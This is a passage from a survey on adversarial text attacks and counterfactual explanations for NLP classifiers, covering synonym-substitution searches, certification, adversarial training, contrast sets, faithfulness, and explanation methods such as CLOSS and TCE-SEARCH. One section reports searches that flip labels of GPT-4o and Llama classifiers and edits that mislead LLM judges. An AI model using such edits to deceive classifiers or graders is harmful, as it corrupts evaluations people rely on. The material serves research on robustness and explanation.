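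Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced bad edits to the lists of substitutes and to the filters meant to catch them. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS, a greedy search, draws on all of a word's senses at once. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a suitable substitute for "recommend", but PWWS also considers "urge", which belongs to a different sense, as in recommending that people stay at home.

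Of the 26,600 substitutions checked that PWWS had made in news items, only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in the wrong sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. Lists based on embeddings contained even fewer synonyms. Among 30 neighbours of a word in the counter-fitted embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in the wrong sense.

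These figures rely on WordNet and on a program that guesses which sense a word has, and no human evaluators checked them. They also set a higher standard than a robustness score requires, because an edit only has to leave the correct label unchanged. Many of these substitutions probably did, since an awkward synonym rarely turns a report on a football match into business news.

The filters performed badly too. When Chiang and Lee tested whether word similarity could separate synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong sense, it scored 0.627, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Word similarity did recognise antonyms almost perfectly, but sentence similarity fell about as much when words were replaced with antonyms as with synonyms, because it depends mainly on how many words two sentences share. Grammar checks also missed most mistakes, reporting an average of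 0.97 errors in sentences where Chiang and Lee had put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form.

*LexFlip* (2026) tests measures of meaning on one-word changes to legal texts, such as replacing the French "doit" (must) with "peut" (may). An entailment model, which checks whether each version follows from the other, did best. Entailment is a more promising filter than similarity, since "may" doesn't imply "must". But the test changes are mostly negations, antonyms and similar contrasts, which are also common in the training data of entailment models, so the result may not carry over to subtler changes.

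### Large language models as classifiers and judges

Most of these studies attacked small classifiers trained for one task. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers. Simple edits flipped at most about 1% of the labels, but a stronger search that used a language model to check similarity of meaning flipped between 47% and 100%, depending on the task and the model.

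Language models also grade other models' answers. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four such judges. In one test, a language model rewrote an answer so that the correct grade flipped, and the judge's grade should have changed too. In other tests, the language model paraphrased the answer or changed its length or layout, and the grade should have stayed the same. None of the judges was reliable in all the tests.

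The judges were more accurate when making yes-or-no decisions than when grading student essays from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected grade to only 40% of the paraphrased essays. Layout changes, such as extra blank lines, generally caused more errors than paraphrases did. Most tests used only ten texts, so 40% means four essays. The score compares the judge's grade with the expected grade, not with the judge's grade for the original essay, so paraphrasing may not have caused some of these mistakes. Dev and colleagues did not search for the most damaging paraphrase, so a search could find worse failures.

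Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its decisions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between a judge's decisions when the same instructions are worded differently, even though human annotators had checked that each wording kept the task the same.

An edit that changes a text's meaning isn't a valid test of robustness, even when the target is a newer model. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies older word-substitution searches to papers that language models then review. In one example, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which alters what the paper claims to do. A careful reviewer might reasonably change its assessment after such an edit.

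### What a failed search proves

A search can fail because no permitted edit flips the label, or because the search missed one that does. So if every edit the search accepts is valid, the model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its accuracy against the worst permitted edits, and a stronger search may lower the measured accuracy.

In Yoo and colleagues' tests with word substitutes from HowNet, 46.4% of BERT's correct labels on film reviews stayed correct when the search used importance ranking, but only 17.6% did when it used a particle swarm.

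In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), one BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 58% under A2T and to 26% under TextFooler. The two searches use different similarity checks, so the larger drop under TextFooler may be due as much to looser checks as to better searching.

Tests that don't search for effective edits are the least informative. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) made a fixed series of changes to a few spam messages, such as replacing letters with digits and adding a friendly closing phrase. None of these changes made a DistilBERT classifier accept a message as genuine. They also made gradient-guided changes to images of digits, which reduced another classifier's accuracy from 98.63% to 0.41%. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data. Their experiments can't establish this, because they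 optimised only the changes to the images.

A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, while counting edits that change the correct answer makes it look less robust. If a test has both faults, its score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the model's robustness.

Certification provides a lower bound on robustness. It starts with a fixed list of substitutes for each word and proves that no combination of them changes the label. One technique, interval bound propagation, works with ranges of values instead of individual texts. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and labels a text "positive" if the total is above zero. If "good" and its substitutes score between 0.5 and 2.3, and "film" and its substitutes score between −0.1 and 0.2, the total for "good film" can't fall below 0.4, so no permitted combination can change the label. The combinations don't have to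 be tested one by one.

The technique carries such ranges from layer to layer of a neural network. The ranges often become wider than anything real texts could produce, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a harmful edit exists. The true accuracy against the worst permitted edits lies between the share of texts with a proof and the share for which a search finds no harmful edit. Researchers are still developing ways, including *S-GBT* (2026), to narrow this gap for word substitutions.

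A certificate covers only the substitutes on its list, and its value depends on how good those substitutes are. If the list treats "baffling" as a synonym for "riveting", the certificate guarantees that swapping one for the other won't change the classifier's prediction, even where it should.

### Does training on edited texts help?

Adversarial training adds edited texts to the training data with their original labels, so that the model learns to ignore the edits. This made HotFlip's character edits succeed less often, but it didn't protect Alzantot and colleagues' classifier against their genetic search on new reviews.

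Morris and colleagues also found that training on edited texts did not make a model significantly harder to fool. From 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 edited texts and its stricter version produced 825. The researchers added each set to the original data and trained BERT five times on each combination. TextFooler's texts slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the stricter version's texts did not. Wrong labels could explain this, since a model trained on a text that calls a film "baffling" but is labeled "positive" learns a mistake. The large difference in size between the two sets could also explain it.

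Yoo and Qi designed A2T, the synonym search that Singh and colleagues used as a baseline, for adversarial training. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), they made the search fast enough to produce new edits during training, as the model changes. They report that training this way made models more robust to A2T and to other word-substitution searches. Producing new edits may help because a model can learn a fixed set without learning to resist similar ones, as Alzantot and colleagues' classifier did.

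A gain in robustness against one search may not hold against a stronger one. In Fazla and colleagues' tests on detecting propaganda, BERT-Attack succeeded on 70% of texts against an ordinary BERT classifier but only 32% against an adversarially trained RoBERTa. Their own beam search succeeded on 98% and 97%, respectively. The classifiers differ in more than their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The beam search also made larger changes to fool RoBERTa, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.55, compared with 0.77 for BERT. RoBERTa may therefore be harder to fool with small edits, a difference that the success rate alone doesn't measure.

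Counterfactual data augmentation, unlike adversarial training, adds edited texts whose correct label has changed, so that the model learns which differences matter. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowd workers to revise film reviews and entailment pairs just enough to change the label. Classifiers trained only on the original texts did badly on the revised ones. Those trained on both did well on both, and the sentiment classifiers among them relied less on irrelevant clues such as a film's genre.

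Later studies found that the benefit does not always extend to other data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reported that models trained on revised entailment pairs generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He (2022) attributed such results to too little variety in the revisions. If most workers make a review negative by changing an adjective, a model learns to rely on adjectives and may miss other signs of a negative review.

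Programs can produce more revisions than people, but then someone has to check the labels. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language models as checkers on 529 revisions of restaurant reviews that crowd workers had written to change the sentiment about the food or the service. According to human labels, 83% of these revisions had changed the sentiment as intended, compared with 94% of those that both models accepted. However, the models also rejected half of the correct revisions, partly for faults that the human labels didn't cover, such as poor fluency. Filtering this strictly may also reduce the variety that Joshi and He found lacking.

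*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of training. For some training examples, the method changes the input in small steps, following the gradient towards a different class. It stores an early version, in which no feature has changed by more than a set limit, as an adversarial example and trains the model to keep the original label for it. If the search reaches the other class, the result serves as a counterfactual explanation. The method compares this result with real members of that class and adjusts the model so that later searches end in more realistic examples.

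The experiments covered four synthetic datasets, four tables of data about people's finances or housing, and the MNIST images of handwritten digits, but no text. On the tables and images, networks trained with this method resisted gradient-based attacks much better than conventionally trained ones. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same, except on one credit dataset, where it fell substantially. Each half of the method improved robustness on its own, but combining them did so most consistently.

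Applying the method to text would require a different way to decide which label an edited input should keep. Altmeyer and colleagues assume that a small enough numerical change doesn't change the correct answer, and text has no equivalent limit. They also found that valid counterfactuals were harder to generate during training on the census data because many of its features are categories, such as a person's type of employment. Text may pose the same difficulty, since every token is a choice between categories.

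## When does a text that changes the output explain the decision?

The same formula can produce an attack or an explanation, but Freiesleben argues that the two differ. He imagines a classifier that always gives the correct label. Changing "Perfect" to "Terrible" in the film review would change this classifier's output, so the edit could help explain the original label. But no edit could make the classifier wrong, so it has counterfactual explanations but no adversarial examples.

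### The correct answer and the distance

Freiesleben builds his definitions from the model f and the distance d:

- An alternative is any input x' for which f(x') differs from f(x). For text, this is the same as a counterfactual text.
- A counterfactual is an alternative for which d(x, x') is as small as possible.
- An adversarial is an alternative for which d(x, x') is less than a chosen limit ε and f(x') is not the correct label for x'.

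The last two definitions overlap, since a counterfactual can have a correct or an incorrect label. If no smaller edit than "Spotless" flips the label, the "Spotless" review is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example.

Keeping the edit small matters more for an explanation than for an attack. Suppose "Terrible" alone flips the label, but the search returns "Terrible performance by the actress", which also flips it. A reader might think that the performer's sex contributed. An attacker may prefer a larger edit, because adversarial examples further past the point where the label changes often work on more models.

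Several edits can also tie for the smallest distance, especially when distance is the number of changed words. An attacker needs only one that works, but someone explaining the decision has to choose which to show. Freiesleben considers the problem of how to choose unsolved.

He also suggests why the formula mostly produces attacks on image classifiers but explanations for tables of data. A classifier is reliable mainly near the examples it trained on. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those with different labels are far apart. The nearest image that the classifier labels differently is therefore likely to be unlike any training image, and the classifier often makes mistakes on such images. Tables have fewer features with simpler relationships, and explanation methods often add rules that keep the result close to real data.

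Text probably falls between the two. Words have meanings, as the columns of a table do, but nearly all possible sentences are missing from the training data.

Freiesleben suggests that knowledge of causes might eventually replace some of the human labelling needed to identify adversarial examples. An edit would then count as adversarial if it changed the output by altering only features that have no causal effect on the correct answer.

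### Four kinds of edit

An edit can change the correct answer, the output, both, or neither. The table shows these four cases for "Perfect performance by the actor", which the classifier labels positive. The "Spotless" result comes from a real test, and the others are invented.

| | Output changes to negative | Output stays positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer changes to negative | "Terrible performance by the actor": a correct change, which can help explain the original label | "Hardly a perfect performance by the actor": a missed change |
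| Correct answer stays positive | "Spotless performance by the actor": an adversarial example | "Superb performance by the actor": correctly unchanged |

A search for edits that change a model's output can't find edits that should change it but don't. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tested for these with contrast sets. To make a contrast set, experts write slightly edited versions of a test example, usually changing the correct answer. They do this without looking at a model's outputs, because the edits might otherwise target the quirks of one model. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the "methodological opposite" of contrast sets.

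One of the original texts is a negative review of a film that has a promising premise and plenty of gags but "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the premise is perfect, the gags are hilarious and the film connects deeply.

A BERT classifier labelled 93.8% of the original film reviews correctly, but only 84.2% of the 488 edited ones. It labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, it probably gave both versions the same label, even though the edit had changed the correct one.

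Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits did not make the reviews noticeably harder for people. On one reading-comprehension dataset, however, the human score fell by 6.8 points, while the model's fell by 15.1.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't prove that it has none. The sets are also hard to produce automatically, because a program usually has to be able to do the task itself to detect that an edit has changed the correct answer. A search can look for large edits that leave the output unchanged, as OutFlip does with requests to a dialogue system, but someone still has to check whether the correct answer has changed.

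Missed changes also limit what a reader can conclude from an explanation. If "Terrible" flips the label but "Hardly a perfect performance" is still labelled positive, the classifier recognises only some kinds of criticism. A reader who sees only the first result may assume that it recognises criticism in general.

### Whether the edit means anything to people

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) treat attacks and explanations as mathematically equivalent and ask why only some of the results seem to explain anything. Wachter and colleagues suggested two reasons. The first was that attacks make small changes to many features, whereas explanations should change only a few. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel often fools an image classifier, and that this change explains nothing even though people can see it.

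The second was that altered images do not represent "possible worlds", or situations that could occur. Browne and Swift find this unconvincing because manipulated images are common, and some still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed.

Their own answer is that an explanation has to use terms that mean something to the person receiving it, such as income or body-mass index rather than the redness of one pixel. The explanation doesn't have to justify the decision. If a hiring decision would have changed had the applicant been of a different race, that fact helps explain the decision and is also a reason to reject it.

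Browne and Swift treat letters, like pixels, as raw data with little meaning. HotFlip's change from "mood" to "mooP", for example, doesn't show a reader why the classifier labelled the original item "world". Whole words usually mean more, but a string of them can still be nonsense, such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

Freiesleben objects that meaningful terms can't distinguish explanations from attacks, because researchers have attacked models that use meaningful features and produced meaningful counterfactuals for images. The edited review supports his objection, since it is an adversarial example even though "spotless" is an ordinary word.

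The two accounts are compatible if one is about whether the model made a mistake, which depends on the correct label, and the other is about whether a person can understand what changed the output, which depends on the meaning of the edit. By these tests, the "Spotless" edit is both an attack and an explanation, because it causes a mistake and shows a developer that the classifier treats a word of praise as criticism.

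### When two methods give the same result

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared specific attack and explanation methods. Most of their proofs assume that the model's score is linear near the original input, so that f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the gradient of the score and b is a constant. The shortest step that changes the score from f(x) to a target s is then

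δ = (s − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The attack method DeepFool takes this step with s = 0, the score at which the label changes. Wachter and colleagues' explanation method minimises the squared gap between the score and the target, plus λ times the distance. (Here λ is the weight on the distance between the inputs, not on the output.) If the distance is squared, the step is

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

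DeepFool's step and the explanation method's step point in the same direction, but the explanation method's is shorter. For example, if w is (3, 4), the original score is −5 and the target is 0, DeepFool's step is (0.6, 0.8), while the explanation method's step with λ = 5 is about (0.5, 0.67). The difference between them shrinks to zero as λ approaches 0.

Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the steps are equal when λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), but this doesn't follow from the formula for the step. In the example, that λ is about 1.04, and the explanation method would stop at a score of −0.2, just before the label changes.

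Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare Wachter and colleagues' explanation method with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which has its own weight, c. The two give the same result if the explanation method reaches its target exactly and c equals (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖². For other settings, they prove upper bounds on how far each attack's result can be from the explanation method's. Each bound is the length of w multiplied by a factor that depends on the methods' settings and on the original and target scores. The bound is smaller when the original score is near the target.

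A third comparison covers methods that search in a compressed representation learned from real data and use a generator to turn the result into a realistic input. The attack method NAE and the explanation method C-CHVAE solve the same problem if they use the same generator and may change every feature. Their results differ by at most

L · (r₁ + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the distances that the two searches move in the compressed representation, and L limits how much the generator's output can change per unit of movement.

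Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the bounds on three datasets about people, covering income, bail and credit, and found no violations. They also checked whether the methods made their largest changes to the same features. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the average rank correlation was 0.92 to 1.00 when both methods followed gradients or both used a generator, and 0.63 to 0.74 when one followed gradients and the other used a generator. Agreement therefore depended more on how the methods searched than on whether their designers meant them for attacks or explanations.

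The experiments probably made the two uses look more alike than they are in practice. To keep the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues let the explanation methods change every feature, including ones such as race and age that these methods usually hold fixed. They also did not check whether the new labels were wrong, so they compared attack methods with explanation methods without separating adversarial examples from other counterfactuals.

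Most of this mathematics does not apply to text, because a step rarely ends exactly at a token's embedding and the jump from one token to another can be too long for a linear approximation. Two nearby points can also correspond to different words. In the earlier invented example, the embeddings of "good" and "fine" were (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). The points (0.77, 0.3) and (0.73, 0.3) are only 0.04 apart, but the first is closer to "good" and the second to "fine". The bound for generators has the same problem, because a small change in the compressed representation can change a whole word.

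Two text searches still have the same best answers if they share a goal, a set of permitted edits and a distance measure. But the permitted edits usually differ, because only attack searches need to preserve the text's meaning.

### Can a meaningless edit reveal more about the model?

If adding a short string of nonsense flips a label, and every readable edit that flips it is larger, the nonsense may show more accurately what the classifier responds to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, provide evidence for this possibility from image classifiers. They argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that people can't recognise but that help predict the correct label.

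They define a feature as any number g(x) calculated from the input x. If the two labels are coded as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·g(x) is above zero, and robust when that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input.

For example, a feature that is always 1 or −1 and matches the label 80% of the time has an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it is useful. If an attacker can always make it disagree with the label, its average falls to −1, so it is not robust. Ordinary training still encourages a classifier to use it, because it improves accuracy on unaltered inputs.

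To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a classifier gave them wrong labels the researchers had chosen. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. For instance, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat".

With wrong labels chosen at random, the new classifier correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, all photographs in a given category received the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible objects would then mislabel ordinary photographs, but the new classifier still labelled 43.7% correctly. The tiny changes must therefore have contained useful information about the categories.

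Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They argue that fixing this requires changing how models are trained.

But a meaningless edit does not always reveal a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples that don't exploit such features and can't be used to train a new classifier to label ordinary images.

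People may also understand some of these features better than they seem to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are closely tied to meaningful features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images.

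Ilyas and colleagues did not test text. The entailment trigger "nobody" is a close parallel because it was useful in the training data but not robust. People can recognise the word, unlike a faint pattern of pixels, so they can understand an explanation based on it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People also have to understand an explanation, so a nonsense edit may reveal something about a model without explaining its decision. But making an explanation easy to accept can make it less accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately represent how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing.

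Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users might make better decisions because the highlighted words would look more convincing than the punctuation marks, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when, for example, a judge uses it to assess a prediction that someone will reoffend.

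They argue that people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue against using correct labels, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. So although the correct label determines whether an edited text is an adversarial example, it doesn't determine whether the text is a faithful explanation. If "Spotless" and "Terrible" both flip the classifier's prediction, both are evidence about the classifier.

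In an example from Freiesleben, a lending model has learned that people with more pets are more likely to repay their loans. An applicant can trick the model by claiming to have two more pets than they do. The same edit also helps explain the decision, because it correctly shows that the number of pets affected it.

An explanation can be easy to understand without being plausible in this sense. The "Spotless" edit, for example, is clear but makes the classifier's decision less convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues against making plausibility a goal, because an explanation can be convincing even when it is unfaithful or the model is wrong.

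Anyone who can run the model can check whether an edit changes the output, but this doesn't show why the output changed. If changing "Perfect" to "Terrible" flips the label, the classifier may be responding to criticism in general, to the word "Terrible" in particular, or to the loss of "Perfect". Testing "Poor performance by the actor" and "Performance by the actor" would help distinguish these possibilities.

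Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, so they recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that current tests rely on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

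Requiring fluent text can also hide part of a model's behaviour. The search may return a sensible edit even if a much smaller nonsensical one would also flip the label. Running the search with and without the requirement could reveal such cases.

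## How well do attack searches work as explanation methods?

A useful counterfactual explanation changes the model's output, changes little of the text and still reads like something a person might write. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, call these properties validity, sparsity and plausibility.

Validity is the share of texts for which a method's edit changes the output. The usual measures of sparsity are the share of tokens changed and the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

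Plausibility is harder to measure. Researchers either ask people to judge it or calculate perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50, so lower values mean more predictable text.

HotFlip and similar attacks search for a few edits that flip the label, so they should do well on validity and sparsity, but nothing in their design makes the edited text plausible.

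### CLOSS

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, kept the gradients and beam search of a white-box attack but let a language model propose the replacement tokens. Their method, CLOSS, works as follows:

1. **Move the embeddings.** Starting from the original embeddings e, the program looks for altered embeddings e′ that minimise the classifier's loss for the target label plus Σ|e′ − e|. The second term penalises movement and favours solutions that leave most tokens alone. The program takes 30 steps and keeps the embeddings from each one.
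2. **Propose real tokens.** BERT learned language by filling in blanks, and the part of it that predicts the missing tokens can be reattached to a classifier built on BERT. The program retrains this part to fit the classifier, feeds in the 30 sets of embeddings, and takes one new token per position from each. This gives 30 candidates for every position.
3. **Choose positions.** A score based on the gradient ranks the positions by importance. The program keeps the top 15%, which is also the largest share of tokens it may change.
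4. **Estimate joint effects.** The program tests random groups of replacements on the classifier and estimates how much each replacement contributes to a group.
5. **Search.** A beam search adds one replacement at a time, trying those with the highest estimates first. It ranks texts by the target label's probability minus the share of tokens changed, and stops at the first text that flips the label.

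CLOSS uses the altered embeddings only to influence the language model's proposals, then runs the classifier on real text. Unlike PEZ, it never rounds an embedding to the nearest token.

### A Shapley value for an edit

The estimates in step 4 are based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. They help when word changes depend on each other. For example, CLOSS changed a review's opening words from "Excellent documentary" to "Very pathetic", and Pope and Fern noticed that each change seemed to depend on the other.

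Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing "Excellent" to "Very" raises the probability of "negative" by 0.10, changing "documentary" to "pathetic" raises it by 0.20, and making both changes raises it by 0.90. The "Very" edit adds 0.10 if applied first and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 if applied second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. The same calculation for "pathetic" gives (0.20 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.50, and the two values add up to 0.90.

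With hundreds of replacements there are too many orders to average over, so CLOSS considers only groups of one fixed size. It scores a replacement by the average effect of groups that contain it minus the average effect of groups that don't. Add a third possible edit, "shock" to "bore", and let the groups be pairs:

| Edit | Effect alone | Effects of pairs with it | Effect of the pair without it | Score |
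|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pathetic" | 0.20 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "Very" | 0.10 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| "bore" | 0.15 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.65 |

If a search ranked the edits by their separate effects, it would combine "pathetic" with "bore" and gain only 0.30. The group scores rank "pathetic" and "Very" highest, and that pair gains 0.90.

Testing replacements in groups also requires few queries. An 80-token text has 12 permitted positions and therefore 360 candidate replacements. CLOSS tests them in groups of six, so 300 queries cover each replacement five times on average. This step uses 300 queries regardless of the text's length.

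### How CLOSS compares with the attacks

Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 film reviews of up to 100 words and on QNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. They also ran several attacks, with and without the rules that make them preserve meaning. The table shows the results for BERT classifiers, with each method limited to changing at most 15% of the tokens.

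| Method | Reviews: failed | Reviews: tokens changed | Reviews: perplexity | QNLI: failed | QNLI: tokens changed | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.1% | 2.8% | 99 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 143 |
| HotFlip, default | 22.8% | 5.2% | 140 | 19.1% | 4.4% | 174 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 4.5% | 4.2% | 129 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 178 |
| TextFooler | 31.9% | 5.7% | 132 | 13.1% | 4.9% | 176 |
| TextFooler, rules removed | 21.0% | 5.2% | 142 | 4.6% | 4.3% | 180 |
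| BERT-Attack, rules removed | 22.2% | 4.7% | 120 | 4.9% | 3.8% | 156 |

A well-tuned HotFlip attack is about as good as CLOSS on validity. The tuning widened HotFlip's beam from 10 to 100 and made the texts derived from one parent change different positions. However, CLOSS made smaller edits, and its texts had clearly lower perplexity.

Removing the meaning rules made TextFooler more successful, but it still failed on a fifth of the reviews. This is probably because it takes its replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, which favour synonyms, so "Terrible" is unlikely to be on its list for "Perfect" even without those rules. Turning an attack into an explanation method can require a new source of replacements as well as looser rules.

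Eight people ranked the grammar of edits to 100 of the reviews, with 1 as the best rank. CLOSS averaged 1.54, BERT-Attack 1.68 and HotFlip 2.50. This comparison included only texts of up to 50 tokens on which all three methods had succeeded, so it doesn't cover the harder cases.

Removing parts of CLOSS shows what each contributes. Without the Shapley estimates, the failure rate on reviews classified by BERT rose from 4.1% to 11.6%, and the share of changed tokens rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. A wider beam didn't make up for removing the estimates. Without the embedding optimisation, and with the original language model instead of the retrained one, failures rose to 8.4%, but perplexity fell slightly, from 99 to 95, and on QNLI from 143 to 122. Following the gradient thus seems to make the edits more effective but the text less natural.

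CLOSS also needs more queries, averaging 537 per review compared with 234 for the tuned HotFlip. Most of its remaining failures seem to come from a lack of good candidates. Raising the number of candidates per position from 30 to 300 cut the failure rate to 0.3%, while testing each replacement ten times as often cut it only to 3.2%.

### What the edits revealed

In one review of a *Columbo* episode, changing "best" to "worst" flipped BERT's label, even though the review still called the plot ingenious and the supporting actors excellent. Pope and Fern suggest that the classifier may respond to a few sentiment words and ignore most of the text.

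The edits to QNLI exposed a more serious weakness. One question asked who the commentators for a Super Bowl broadcast were, and its passage mentioned a broadcasting agreement but no commentators. Replacing "commentators" with "agreements" made the question nonsensical, yet the classifier now labeled the passage as answering it, apparently because it was counting shared words. Like the "Spotless" review, this edit is both an adversarial example and a useful explanation.

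Other edits explain less. CLOSS can replace tokens but not delete them, and in one review it changed "loved this" to the non-word "lovedoo", which may have been a substitute for deleting the praise. The edit shows a reader that "loved" mattered, but not what wording the classifier would classify as criticism.

### Searching without the gradient

MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters published in 2021, uses the gradient less than HotFlip, which relies on it to choose both the word to replace and the new word. According to *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024), MiCE uses the gradient to choose which parts of a text to blank out, and a trained language model called T5 then fills the blanks. In the review "Perfect performance by the actor", for example, MiCE might use the gradient to select "Perfect", and T5 would suggest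 a replacement.

MiCE still requires white-box access, and its editor learned to make only one kind of edit, so a user who wants to preserve sentence structure rather than individual words may have to retrain it. Gilo and Markovitch designed TCE-SEARCH to avoid both limitations. It needs only the classifier's scores, and the user can choose any distance measure. Its language models need training once per dataset, but not again when the distance measure changes.

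TCE-SEARCH can replace, insert or delete words. Some replacements come from a language model trained on texts with the target label, and others from lists of words that are unusually common in such texts. For sentiment, it also tries antonyms. It discards any candidate whose loss under a second language model is more than 1.5 times that of the original.

To decide which candidate to edit next, the program calculates

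(1 − w) × distance from the original + w × shortfall

The shortfall is how far the target label's probability is below the required level, as a fraction of that level. Suppose the required probability is 0.5. Candidate A has a distance of 0.2 and a probability of 0.4, so its shortfall is 0.2. Candidate B has a distance of only 0.1, but its probability is 0.1, so its shortfall is 0.8. The program prefers the lower total:

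| w | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The search starts with w = 1, when only the output matters, and halves w after each round. Early rounds find some edit that works, and later rounds look for a smaller edit. Wachter and colleagues' method instead raises the weight on the output.

Before it edits anything, the program also finds the closest training text with the target label, which it returns if it finds nothing better. Its results are therefore always valid, although this fallback text may have little in common with the original.

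Gilo and Markovitch compared their search, TCE-SEARCH, with MiCE on four sentiment datasets, using a RoBERTa classifier. Measured by changed words, MiCE stayed much closer to the original on Yelp reviews (a distance of 0.27 per word, against 0.56 for TCE-SEARCH) and Amazon reviews (0.32 against 0.45). TCE-SEARCH was closer on single-sentence film reviews (0.21 against 0.26), and the two were about equal on tweets about airlines. Distances as large as 0.56 suggest that TCE-SEARCH often ran out of time on the longer reviews and returned a training text.

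TCE-SEARCH did better than MiCE on all four datasets when the researchers measured similarity of meaning or of sentence structure. This is partly because TCE-SEARCH minimised whichever distance they were measuring, while they only picked the closest of ten candidates from MiCE. TCE-SEARCH could also run its language models 2,000 times, compared with roughly 1,080 for MiCE. The comparison supports the claim that a search without gradients can adapt to different users' needs, but not that it finds smaller edits in general.

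### Genetic and greedy search for explanations

None of these methods keeps a population of texts and recombines them, as a genetic search does. Lutnik's master's thesis, *Characterizing Counterfactual Explanation Search Spaces* (2024), compares genetic, greedy and gradient-guided searches for explaining the decisions of language models trained on code, which classify pieces of C++ code as vulnerable or not. Speed matters because programmers want explanations while they work. An earlier method for code produced explanations that 83.3% of interviewed users found useful, but each explanation took between 30 seconds and 10 minutes to produce.

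The gradient-guided search scores each token's importance using integrated gradients, a technique that shifts the input gradually towards an empty baseline and averages the gradient along the way. The benchmark for all three methods is an exhaustive search, which tries every combination of changes up to a fixed number.

Greedy and genetic search took less time per counterfactual than exhaustive search. Gradient-guided search took 14 times as long per counterfactual as exhaustive search, because 90% of its runs found nothing. When ranked by time to the first counterfactual, however, greedy search was fastest, followed by gradient-guided, genetic and exhaustive search. Both rankings can hold if gradient-guided search is quick on the few inputs where it succeeds.

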